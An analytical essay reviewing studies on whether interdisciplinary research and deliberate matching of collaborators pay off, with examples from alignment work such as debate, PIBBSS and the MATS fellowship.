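Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the most-cited 5% after eight years. The table gives the percentage of papers from the 1990s that were hits.

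| Bulk of the sources | No unusual element | Unusual element |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional than the median paper | 2.05% | 5.33% |
| More conventional than the median paper | 5.82% | 9.11% |

Papers that were mostly conventional but had some unusual pairs had the highest hit rate. The two effects are almost perfectly additive, although people often take the result to mean that the mixture is special. The hit rate is about 3.3 percentage points higher for papers with unusual pairs, whether or not the rest of the paper is conventional, and about 3.8 points higher for mostly conventional papers, whether or not they have unusual pairs. Papers with both features made up only 6.7% of the total, so they account for only about one hit in eight.

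Uzzi and colleagues found that 49.7% of papers with three or more authors cited unusual pairs of journals, compared with 36.1% of solo papers, and that they were just as conventional otherwise. The study did not look at the authors' disciplines, so this result is about team size. Journal pairs that cross disciplines are also not necessarily unusual, since only 40.1% of those in the 1990s were rarer than chance.

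### Researchers who publish far from home

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, looked at the authors' backgrounds. They trained a model on past papers to predict which topics and journals researchers would combine next, then scored each new paper by how low a probability the model gave its combination. They used about 10 million biomedical papers published up to 2000 for the main results, and smaller sets of physics papers and patents to check them.

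Surprising papers were more likely to be hits, defined as the most-cited 10% of a year's papers. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of topics were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those that cited the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely. The two kinds of surprise were almost unrelated. The paper describing a 1990s tool for searching DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for how surprising its mix of cited journals was, but only the 15th for its topics, and it became one of the most cited papers ever.

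Shi and Evans then measured three kinds of novelty to learn where surprising papers come from. Career novelty is high when one author has published in an unlikely mix of journals. Team novelty is high when the authors' combined publications span an unlikely mix of journals. Expedition novelty is the average distance between the journals where the authors usually publish and the journal where the paper appeared.

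The chance of a hit rose slowly with career and team novelty, and much faster with expedition novelty. Papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, even when the team was not unusually mixed. By this measure, two physicists who solve a biology problem and publish the solution in a biology journal are more likely to produce a hit than a physicist and a biologist who write for either audience.

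The 3.5 figure may be inflated because Shi and Evans could study only published papers, and a journal's reviewers may accept an outsider's paper only if it is exceptionally good. The cutoff for a hit was the same for every paper in a given year, so an outsider may also gain by publishing in a field where people cite more. Among patents, expeditions had no significant advantage. Shi and Evans suggest this is because inventors range so widely that distance no longer distinguishes unusual work. They describe all their results as correlations.

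Citations and prizes also diverged. Nobel-winning papers in medicine had surprising topics but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans think this is because prize committees belong to a discipline and tend to reward work within it. According to earlier research reviewed in *Adapting to LLMs* (2025), outsiders are freer to ignore a field's conventions but have more trouble getting recognition. Outsiders to alignment could have the same trouble if the people who judge their work all belong to the same forum.

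### Fewer papers and more attention

The main evidence on costs comes from a study of 854 scientists and about 32,000 of their articles, which Leahey (2017) summarises in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko scored each article by the disciplines in its reference list:

score = 1 − Σ s_ij × p_i × p_j

Here p_i is the share of references from discipline i, and s_ij is the similarity of disciplines i and j, which is 1 for a discipline and itself. The sum runs over every combination of i and j. If 90% of references come from machine learning and 10% from psychology, and the similarity between the two is 0.1, the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.09), or 0.16. An even split would raise it to 0.45. If the 10% came from statistics instead of psychology, with a similarity of 0.7 to machine learning,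 the score would be only 0.05.

A scientist at the 80th percentile for this score published 24 articles and had about 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. The citation figures leave out the effect of writing fewer papers. When Leahey and colleagues included it, they estimated a slightly negative overall effect on citations. Individual scientists also published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so their lower output is not explained only by less productive people choosing such work.

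Leahey and colleagues conclude that most of the time is spent planning and carrying out the research, and reviewers did not seem to be the main obstacle. In two journals where the team had data, interdisciplinary papers took no longer to get through review. Among working papers the scientists had posted online, those that later appeared in a journal were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that did not.

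Citing many closely related disciplines did not reduce output. Scientists who wrote separate papers in different disciplines were more productive than average, and only those who combined distant disciplines within a paper were less productive. In a small survey, researchers who wrote more interdisciplinary papers reported less clear communication, though the differences were only marginally significant.

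The penalty was smaller when the co-authors had worked together before. This complicates the earlier finding that teams of strangers do more original work, because strangers from different disciplines have to learn each other's vocabulary as well as habits. A computer scientist and a psychologist may not benefit from the effort they put into their first paper together until they write a second.

All 854 scientists belonged to university research centres with industry partners and had published at least one paper. Someone who left research after an interdisciplinary project came to nothing would not be in the data, so the true downside of interdisciplinary work could be larger.

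### How far apart the disciplines are

Some earlier studies found that interdisciplinary papers get more citations, others found fewer, and others found no difference. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este, 2015) therefore splits interdisciplinarity into variety (how many disciplines a paper cites), balance (how evenly it cites them) and disparity (how different they are from one another). It uses 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and one branch of physics.

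A combined score, similar to the one Leahey and colleagues used, was unrelated to citations after five years, but its three components were each related to them. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a citation score about a sixth of a standard deviation higher. The same increase in balance was associated with a score about a tenth of a standard deviation lower, and in disparity with a score about a twentieth lower. These effects are small, but they agree with Uzzi and colleagues' finding that a strong home discipline with a few outside sources does better than an even mixture.

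Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also report an inverted U for all three measures, meaning that citations rise up to a point and then fall. Their coefficients suggest that citations peak at a disparity of about 0.29, roughly two standard deviations below the average paper's 0.58, so for nearly all papers greater disparity goes with fewer citations. For variety, the peak is at about 18 disciplines, while the average paper cites eight or nine, so citing more disciplines goes with more citations for nearly all papers.

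Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, found instead that citations over 13 years rose with distance, or disparity, though by less and less. They agreed about variety and balance. They also found that interdisciplinarity changes how citations build up over time, so the five-year window may explain much of the conflict. If so, distant combinations are mainly slow to gain readers rather than unpopular.

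*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (2015) also links greater distance between the disciplines a paper cites to more citations. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), that analysis covered 9.2 million articles, and for 69.9% of the pairs of disciplines it examined, articles that cited both tended to be cited more. But results for pairs of disciplines are hard to compare with results for whole papers, and Yegros-Yegros and colleagues note that the analysis did not control for other differences between papers.

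Alignment researchers should probably not give much weight to a citation penalty that may fade after a decade. The delay is a bigger problem for them. If they take ten years to notice a useful idea from biology, it may come too late for the AI systems it was supposed to help with.

### Grants and coordination

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham et al., 2016) supports a long-standing complaint among interdisciplinary researchers that funders turn them down. The study covered all 18,476 proposals, including rejected ones, made over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which funds basic research in every discipline. It measured interdisciplinarity with a method biologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how distantly related they are. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was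 to be funded, even after adjustments for its main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

This could mean that reviewers are biased against such proposals, or that the proposals were weaker. Grant panels judge plans, and plans that join distant fields may be more likely to fail. The results of Leahey and colleagues suggest that some caution would be justified if a panel had to predict which projects would be finished on time.

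Coordination problems seem to come more from distance between institutions than from distance between disciplines. Cummings and Kiesler's *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005) covers 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with lead researchers from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects spread over more universities did worse.

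Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, repeated the work with 491 projects. When more universities took part, researchers did less to coordinate, such as dividing up tasks and passing on knowledge, and produced fewer results. The lack of coordination statistically explained the shortfall in results. If it also caused the shortfall, a project with people at four universities needs someone to spend more time organising it, but researchers on such projects usually did less.

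Recent data from research on human–AI teams, a subject close to alignment, also suggest that institutions divide researchers more than disciplines do. Zhou and Karaman estimated that two people were 70 times more likely to write together if they worked in the same subject area, and 967 times more likely if they worked at the same institution. The ratio for institutions is larger partly because there are hundreds of institutions and far fewer subject areas, so two random authors hardly ever share an institution, while coauthors often do. Even so, a computer scientist is probably more likely to write with a psychologist at the same institution than with one on another continent.

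Teams also need more than a mix of disciplines. Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 scientific working groups. Diverse groups produced more papers and citations, but the benefit came from how much their members actually worked across disciplines. Boix Mansilla, Lamont and Sato, who studied nine research networks, argue that success depends on emotions and personal interaction as well as on combining ideas.

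### Lower averages and more hits

Interdisciplinary researchers publish less and have a harder time getting grants, yet the most surprising expeditions are far more likely to produce a hit. Both can be true if interdisciplinary work has more variable results. Leahey and colleagues found this pattern when they compared each scientist's more and less interdisciplinary papers. The standard deviation of citations was 30.4 for the more interdisciplinary ones and 24.2 for the others, so they included more successes and more flops.

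Unpublished failures also matter. Suppose 100 ordinary projects lead to 80 papers, and 10% of those, or eight, are hits. Expeditions to distant fields have a hit rate of 35%, if Shi and Evans's figure holds.

| Projects | Papers published | Hit rate among papers | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| 100 expeditions, fairly successful | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| 100 expeditions, mostly unsuccessful | 20 | 35% | 7 |

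In this example, expeditions produce more hits if at least 23 in 100 reach publication. Nobody has measured the actual share, because databases of papers don't include abandoned projects.

Researchers and funders should also see the risk differently. A doctoral student with time for three projects has less than a 1% chance of publishing no papers if each project has an 80% chance of publication. If each has a 40% chance, the risk rises to about 22%. A funder with a hundred projects can accept those odds, but a student who needs a job may not be able to. This is a reason to support researchers long enough to recover from a failed project, and not to judge them by how many papers they wrote.

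### What other disciplines have given alignment

No one has measured how often alignment papers draw on distant disciplines or how successful those papers are. The only evidence is individual cases, and people remember the ones that worked.

Debate is a good example from theoretical computer science. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The argument that this could work came from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge with limited time who checks a single system's answer can settle problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that nearly all theorists believe is much larger.

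In a small test, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. The theory had a serious gap, because an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation. In 2023, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras designed forms of debate that need far less.

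Debate also depends on how people judge arguments, which complexity theory doesn't cover. Irving and Amanda Askell therefore called in 2019 for social scientists to join alignment research and run experiments on people. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This is progress, although judging answers about a short story is much easier than judging a plan by a system far more capable than any human.

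The original debate proposal did not need a mixed team, because Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science. In 2018, a mixed team of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compared an AI system's objective to a contract. No contract can cover every situation, and economists have studied what goes wrong when an employee follows an incomplete one to the letter. Legal scholars add that courts and customs fill many of the gaps. If a contract tells a builder to deliver bricks quickly, everyone understands that driving through a garden to do it isn't allowed.

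The analysis of incomplete instructions came from economics, the idea of outside rules that complete them came from law, and the problem came from computer science. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield combined these into a research agenda for building AI that can use such rules. The agenda describes the problem usefully, but they did not build a system that solves it, so their work is harder to call a success than debate is.

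#### Programmes built to bring in other disciplines

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began running fellowships in 2022 for people from fields such as biology, physics and the social sciences who want to work on alignment. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who was a PIBBSS affiliate, produced one of its best-known results with the physicist Paul Riechers and others.

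Shai and colleagues used computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how well a process can be predicted from its past. Suppose a hidden machine with three internal states produces a stream of symbols. An ideal observer can't see the states but can track the probability of each, and these three probabilities correspond to a point inside a triangle. As more symbols arrive, the point jumps around and gradually traces a fractal. The researchers trained a small language model on such a stream and looked for the same fractal in its internal activity, where they found it with a simple linear calculation.

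The physics had predicted what the pattern would look like, which is rare in interpretability research. The result concerns a small model and an artificial stream of symbols, so it does not show that anyone can read a frontier model's beliefs in the same way. Shai and Riechers later founded a research organisation, Simplex, to pursue the idea.

This fits the pattern of an expedition, in which outsiders bring a method to someone else's problem, but it is a single success. Estimating what PIBBSS adds would require following all its fellows, including those who returned to their old field without publishing on alignment, and comparing them with similar applicants it rejected.

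The UK AI Security Institute is attempting something similar with more money. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund initially worth £15 million, and invited proposals from areas including economics, cognitive science and complexity theory. Work that combines distant fields gains citations slowly, so it will be years before anyone can judge the fund by them. The institute could learn something sooner by recording which projects researchers abandon, which would also provide the missing failure rate.

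### Joining safety and ethics research

The gap that people in alignment discuss most is between two closely related fields, safety and ethics. Researchers in both mostly study the same AI systems and often publish at the same conferences, but the two groups seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller, who measured the split, want to close it with shared benchmarks, venues and methods. They did not test any of these, but evidence from other fields gives some idea of which is most promising.

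A shared benchmark would require a model to do well on both groups' concerns at once. Roytburg and Miller suggest testing whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups of people fairly. This would take little coordination, since each side could design its own half, and it would reveal cases where improving one property damages the other.

Combining scores from two fields into one number can hide important differences between models. A model that scores 90 for resisting attacks and 50 for fairness has the same average as one that scores 70 on both, but hardly anyone in either field would consider them equally good. Reporting the two scores separately would keep the benefit of measuring both and avoid the argument over how much each should count.

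Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral student events that require co-authorship between technical and social scientists, with mixed panels of reviewers. They praise the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a start, but note that even its call for papers puts the topics in separate tracks.

Mixed review panels may help less than hoped. Leahey and colleagues found that the main difficulty comes before review, and Yegros-Yegros and colleagues cite evidence that even multidisciplinary panels judge work by the standards of single disciplines. A technical team could also satisfy a co-authorship rule by adding a sociologist's name a week before the deadline, which would lower the measured homophily without changing the research. Paying two people to work on a problem together for six months would address the difficulties that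 researchers report, particularly if the pair could then do a second project.

The proposal to share methods fits the evidence best. Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics researchers use interpretability tools to find out why a model treats groups differently. Safety researchers could in turn decide which human values a system should follow by using participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help shape it. Each exchange brings a few outside ideas to a field's existing problem without requiring either side to adopt the other's whole agenda. But borrowing works only if the borrower knows what already exists, and interpretability researchers have annoyed specialists in language processing by reinventing their methods.

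#### The case for staying partly separate

Roytburg and Miller's account of the dispute between ethics and safety researchers suggests that the barriers to collaboration are at least as much intellectual as social and institutional, although they think the social and institutional ones are greater. Many ethics researchers believe that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Many safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to turn into changes to a model. These are disagreements about what matters and what counts as a solution, and a shared conference would not settle them. Co-authorship data can't show which kind of barrier is stronger, because both would produce the same gap between the two groups.

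Some separation between safety and ethics researchers may also be useful. It makes their agreement more convincing, as it did for the drug claims that separate teams confirmed, and it lets each group keep working on problems that a merged field might drop. Outsiders are also freer to criticise. A safety researcher whose next grant depends on a joint programme may be slower to point out that an ethics proposal won't work, and an ethics researcher in the same position is just as likely to hold back about a safety proposal.

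Separation also has drawbacks. Ethics researchers study transparency and safety researchers study interpretability, and both want to know why a model gave a particular answer. If neither group reads the other's work, they will duplicate some of it. Roytburg and Miller also argue that governments get incomplete information from each side, because safety reports contain little about bias and ethics guidelines contain little about catastrophic risk.

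Most of these problems come from researchers not reading or talking to each other, and they can reduce them without writing papers together. A safety researcher can cite work on transparency, attend a workshop or send a draft to a critic in ethics without the months of coordination that a joint project needs. Joint projects make sense where neither side can answer the question alone, such as whether a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests also refuses harmless requests more often when they are written in a minority dialect. A safety researcher may not recognise the dialect, and an ethics researcher may not have access to the safeguard.

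## Matching researchers deliberately

A computer scientist who needs a psychologist for a joint project may not know which psychologists study the problem, who has time, or whom they could work with for a year. Economists call the time and effort of finding a collaborator a search cost, and several organisations have tried to lower it by bringing researchers together.

For matching to improve research, two people must meet, decide that they suit each other, form a team, do the work, and produce something better than they would have produced otherwise. The last step is the hardest to observe, because nobody can see the papers the pair would have written with other people. Suppose an event introduces 1,000 pairs, ten of them apply for a grant together, and four of those publish a paper. If three of the papers replaced equally good ones the researchers would have written with someone else, the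 event improved one project, and its organisers can't tell which. Most studies of matching don't follow pairs beyond the grant application.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomised who met whom at Harvard Medical School. In 2012 the school offered up to $800,000 for projects using advanced medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The 402 participants went to randomly assigned rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes half stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other.

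Boudreau and colleagues estimate that sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together by 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. That is a large effect for one evening, but it is only marginally significant and rests on very few pairs. Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied together, about eight more than would have done so at the rate for pairs in different rooms.

Prior collaboration mattered far more. About 40 of the pairs had published together before, and six of those pairs (15%) applied together. Most people also brought partners from elsewhere, since 148 of the 224 applications included only one person from the events.

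The percentages that Boudreau and colleagues report make it possible to work out which pairs benefited from sharing a room.

| Pairs who applied together | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

Sharing a room made a difference only for pairs who already worked in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to hope that a single evening will start interdisciplinary projects. Harvard wanted to bring together imaging specialists and clinicians who knew the medical problems, but two imaging specialists had a 0.41% chance of applying together, about twice the 0.19% for an imaging specialist and a clinician.

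### What the same people published

Grant applications are only plans, so Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the Harvard participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. They also had data from electronic badges that recorded who had stood face to face for at least a minute. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs.

On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers a pair later wrote together. Lane and colleagues argue that this average combines opposite effects. They estimate that talking led to 1.17 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and 0.98 fewer for pairs in the same area. Pairs with no overlap, who made up 85.5% of all pairs, showed no clear benefit.

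The gain for partial overlap is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval (−0.21 to 2.56) includes zero. A pair could overlap partly only if at least one member's proposal covered two clinical areas. About 4% of proposals did, so the result depends on roughly a dozen people. Lane and colleagues also inferred the effect of talking from the effect of sharing a room. Sharing a room made a pair about 13 percentage points more likely to talk, so they in effect multiplied the gain from sharing a room by about eight. Before that step, the gain was 0.2 papers per pair, or about 16 papers among the roughly 80 partly overlapping pairs who shared a room.

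One busy partnership could write 16 papers in six years. The average pair wrote 0.03 papers together, but the standard deviation was 1.0, so at least one pair must have written more than 30.

The loss for people in the same area is also uncertain. The standard error in Lane and colleagues' regression table implies a confidence interval that includes zero, although the narrower interval in their text does not. They suggest that people in the same field may see each other as rivals, and report that same-field pairs who talked cited each other about three fewer times. But their model predicts −2.2 citations for these pairs, which is impossible. The size of the effect therefore can't be right, even if its direction is.

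At the Harvard events, sharing a room helped people in the same clinical area to apply for grants together, but those pairs seemed to publish less together afterwards. If Lane and colleagues are right about the direction of this effect, an organiser who judged the events by grant applications would have drawn the wrong lesson.

### Common ground and complementary skills

Lane and colleagues found better evidence that moderate overlap in research topics helps when they looked at how ideas passed between people. They compared the subject keywords on each person's papers before and after the event. Among pairs who had shared 3 to 11 keywords beforehand, talking increased the proportion of later keywords that one person had picked up from the other, from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new keywords per person, roughly the number on one paper. Talking had little effect on pairs who had shared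 fewer than 3 keywords or more than 11.

There is a plausible reason for this. Two people have complementary skills when each has something the problem needs and the other lacks. They also need enough common ground to recognise what the other can contribute. For example, an interpretability researcher might find a signal inside a language model that may indicate deception, but have no good examples of lies to test it on. A psychologist who designs experiments on lying could supply them. The project would probably fail if the psychologist couldn't tell a model that is deceiving someone from one that is playing a character, or if the interpretability researcher saw no need for a control condition. Another interpretability researcher would understand the problem immediately, but might have no better examples and might be trying to publish the same finding first.

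How much common ground a pair needs also depends on how long they have to talk. An evening may be enough for two cancer researchers to spot a joint project, while people from distant fields must first learn what problems the other works on. The Harvard study can't test this, because everyone got 90 minutes.

### Labs that moved because of asbestos

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied much longer contact. In 1996 the French government banned asbestos from public buildings, including the Jussieu science campus in Paris. Over the next 17 years, the organisation in charge of removing it moved labs around the campus, often at short notice and with little regard for which neighbours the labs wanted. Between 1997 and 2010, the moves brought together 383 pairs of labs that had been in different buildings and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

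Becoming neighbours raised a pair's chance of publishing together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly 3.5 times the average rate of 0.4%. Collaboration had not been rising before the moves, which suggests that labs hadn't arranged to be near their favourite partners. The increase didn't appear until two years after the moves, so a study that followed the labs for only 18 months would have found no effect.

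The effect was clearest for labs that had little in common beforehand, judged by the keywords on their papers. Their chance of collaborating rose by 1.8 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.6 points for labs with similar interests. The pattern at Harvard was the opposite. In Paris, labs with similar interests may already have known one another from conferences, so they had less to gain from becoming neighbours. The dissimilar labs also had years to find a shared problem.

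Separation had no clear effect on average. Catalini concludes that proximity mainly helps people discover each other, and that once they have, they can keep working together at a distance. The estimates are noisy, though, and labs with similar interests seemed to collaborate less after they were separated.

Catalini also has some evidence that when neighbouring labs published together, they were 1.36 times more likely than before to produce a paper in the top quarter for citations. They also seemed to write more papers in the bottom quarter. Being close makes it easier to put effort into a strong idea, but also to try a weak one that wouldn't justify a trip across town.

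#### Partners who lose out

While labs were displaced and had new neighbours, the share of their on-campus collaboration that involved other labs fell by 2.1 percentage points. Work with new partners in the same building increased, but work with new partners elsewhere on campus fell by more than twice as much. The moves may have given labs worse neighbours than they would have chosen, or taken up their time.

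Studies that compare pairs can miss this kind of loss. If a lab works with its new neighbour instead of a lab across the campus, the neighbouring pair counts as a success and the lost partnership lowers the comparison group's collaboration rate, so the estimated benefit is too large. The same problem could affect any alignment programme that counts the partnerships it created but not those it displaced.

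### What Scialog's discussion groups add

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a US nonprofit that funds science, has collected unusually detailed data on how teams form. At its Scialog conferences, about 50 early-career scientists spend three days in discussion groups. An algorithm chooses the groups, mixing disciplines and methods while keeping apart people who already know each other well. Participants then pick their own teammates and write proposals, and RCSA funds five to eight proposals per conference.

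Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, looked at teams of three from four of these conferences. Fifty-two trios submitted a proposal together, and 113,908 possible trios did not. They measured contact in scaled minutes, which are the minutes a session lasted divided by the number of people in the group. Ten scaled minutes could be half an hour in a group of three or an hour and a half in a group of nine. Their model is

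log odds of a joint proposal = −9.9 + 0.31a + 0.26b + 0.19c + 0.086d

Here a is the time all three people spent in the same group. The other terms cover time in separate groups, when all three pairs met (b), only two pairs met (c) or only one pair met (d).

In the model, a trio with no contact has odds of e^−9.9 of producing a proposal, or about one in 20,000. Ten scaled minutes together add 3.1 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 22 and raises the chance to about one in 900. An organiser can therefore improve a trio's odds a great deal, and nearly every trio will still produce no proposal. If 60 people split into 20 groups of three for half an hour and had no other contact, the model would predict 0.02 proposals from those trios.

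The model also suggests that people who might form a team should all meet at once. If each of the three pairs meets separately for ten scaled minutes, the odds rise about 13-fold, less than with a single session for all three people. If only one pair meets, the odds rise 2.4-fold.

Zajdela and Landry say these results are not causal evidence. The algorithm grouped people partly by their interests and backgrounds, which could also affect whether they teamed up. The trios also overlap heavily. At a conference with 60 participants, each person belongs to 1,711 possible trios, so the data contain much less information than 113,908 independent cases would.

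#### Schedules that RCSA could have used

An earlier study of pairs, *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to showing that contact causes collaboration. For one conference, it combined 50 of the algorithm's best arrangements for the small groups with 50 for the larger ones, giving 2,500 possible schedules. The organisers had chosen among arrangements that the algorithm scored as equal or nearly so. If contact made no difference, the people who ended up collaborating should have had about as much time together under the other schedules as under the real one.

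The real schedule gave them more time together than over 99% of the alternatives did. The only exceptions had the same small groups as the real conference. Among pairs who had not known each other at all, the odds of collaborating were 8.7 times as high for those who shared a small group as for those who could have shared one under another schedule but didn't.

This is good evidence that small groups help to create teams, but it is weaker than the reported significance of one in 100,000 suggests. That figure treats the 2,500 schedules as independent, although they reuse the same 50 small-group arrangements. An arrangement picked at random from the 50 would have had a one in 50 chance of ranking first. The organisers also used other criteria to make the final choice, and someone who knew the participants might have favoured promising combinations.

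The conferences were good at creating teams, but Zajdela and colleagues found that neither time together nor prior acquaintance had a significant effect on whether a proposal won funding. There is no sign that the judges considered proposals from teams with more contact to be better.

#### Meeting online

Many alignment programmes are remote, so it matters whether this works online. RCSA (2025), summarising a study that its own staff helped to write, reports that time in assigned groups had a similar effect on team formation online and in person. The study covered 573 participants at nine Scialogs, five of them virtual. At the virtual meetings, 80% of participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88% in person, and these meetings were about half as effective at building a wider community. Informal contact seems to account for much of the difference. RCSA tried to recreate it with an online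 happy hour, but people were tired after a day of video calls and fewer came.

Online meetings may therefore be adequate for finding a partner, although remote teams were less likely than on-site ones to think of an idea together. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because it affected people's mood and workload as well as where they met.

### Trials that could go further

Nasir and Vyborny (2021) registered a trial, *Researcher matching + coaching*, that would cover nearly every step from meeting to results. They planned to randomise about 550 people. Everyone would get written guidance and a webinar, and half would also attend an event to form teams across countries, take a workshop on writing proposals and receive feedback. The outcomes were to include research and policy work as well as funding applications. The registry entry, last updated in July 2021, contains no results.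 The trial could not show whether any benefit came from the matching or the coaching, because the same people would get both.

Larger trials have become easier to run. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a worldwide randomised experiment that used publication databases to find researchers and gave them automated feedback on their preprints. The same approach could test introductions, although this experiment did not match researchers with each other. An organiser could find pairs of alignment researchers with related interests, introduce a random half of the pairs, and compare both groups' publications years later.

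### How alignment programmes match people

The best-documented alignment programme is the MATS fellowship, whose mentors run separate "streams", each with its own research topic. An unsigned analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, describes how selection changed in summer 2026. It appears to be an internal evaluation, but some of its figures are inconsistent, so they are best treated as approximate.

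Before 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026, about 2,200 applicants first went through a central review. A language model screened out the weakest applications, then scored the rest for research, technical and soft skills. About 600 applicants advanced and chose which mentors to apply to. Each stream then ranked its applicants, and about 120 received offers.

The central review decides whom the mentors see, but each mentor still chooses separately. This can produce a poor set of matches even if every mentor chooses well. Suppose two mentors each have one place, and the figures show how much good work each pairing would produce.

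| | Fellow X | Fellow Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor A | 10 | 9 |
| Mentor B | 8 | 3 |

If mentor A chooses first and takes X, mentor B gets Y and the total is 13. If A takes Y instead, A loses one point, but B gains five and the total is 17. A central matcher could find this better pairing, but only with reliable estimates of how well each pair would work together. The Scialog results suggest that such estimates would be poor, so letting mentors choose may work nearly as well.

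The scoring also affects which skills enter the field. For applicants to empirical streams, research skills make up half of the total score. Reviewers multiply the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. On a ten-point scale, a biologist's 9 would become 5.4, below a machine-learning researcher's 6. This may be a fair guess about who can produce a paper within a few months, but it works against people with unfamiliar methods, whose research can take longer to produce results.

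#### Publications and survey answers

Of the 75 fellows whose last MATS cohort was 6.0 or 6.1, 57 (76%) have published since. For cohort 9.0 the figure is 12 out of 87, but those fellows had only about six months to publish, compared with two years for cohort 6.0. Neither figure measures what MATS contributed, because there is no comparison group. People who get into a competitive programme would probably have published something anyway.

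The same analysis provides some evidence of this. A formula based only on application data ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't 72% to 78% of the time. The formula was tested on the same small groups used to build it, so its true accuracy is probably lower. Even so, part of the programme's apparent success could be predicted from the fellows' applications.

A companion analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, covers a 2025 survey with 123 respondents but gives no response rate. For cohorts 5.0 to 8.1, the survey table has 96 people and the publication tracker has 295, so at most about a third seem to have replied. Those who replied may be unusually successful. All six respondents from cohort 5.0 reported a publication, while the tracker lists publications for only 14 of that cohort's 26 fellows.

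The written conclusions don't match the survey results either. In the conclusions, professional connections and a stronger CV rank above skills as the main benefits of MATS. In the table, research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The employment figures look wrong too. For the latest cohort, the survey lists 94% of respondents as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. The two categories can overlap, but it is hard to believe that every respondent worked at a frontier lab.

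MATS could learn much more from its own applicants. When a mentor considers two people equally good, MATS could choose between them by coin toss and follow both for several years. This would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including the salary, the training and the line on a CV. To isolate the effect of *matching*, MATS would have to randomly assign admitted fellows to mentors equally willing to take them, then compare those who got their preferred mentor with those who didn't.

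#### Other programmes and shared offices

SPAR, a part-time remote programme, also lets mentors propose projects and choose among applicants. AI Safety Camp forms small teams around projects that research leads propose. Each team works together from the start, which the Scialog model favours, but members who join a lead's project may have little say in what they study.

Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI mostly leave people to find each other. This makes them more like the buildings in Paris, where new collaborations took at least two years to appear. An office that counts joint papers after one year will probably underestimate its effect. If it counts only papers its members wrote together, it will miss any partnerships with outsiders that those papers replaced.

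Nobody seems to have compared participants in SPAR, AI Safety Camp or these offices with similar people who didn't take part. This would be easiest for the programmes that turn many people away, because they already know who they rejected.

### Mentors' time

Better matching does not create more mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for each cohort of 120 fellows, so a typical mentor takes one fellow, and there are 22 applicants for every mentor. This ratio alone doesn't prove that mentors are the bottleneck, since the limit could also be money, office space or the number of applicants ready for research. But a program with enough money can rent another office within months, while an experienced alignment researcher takes years to train.

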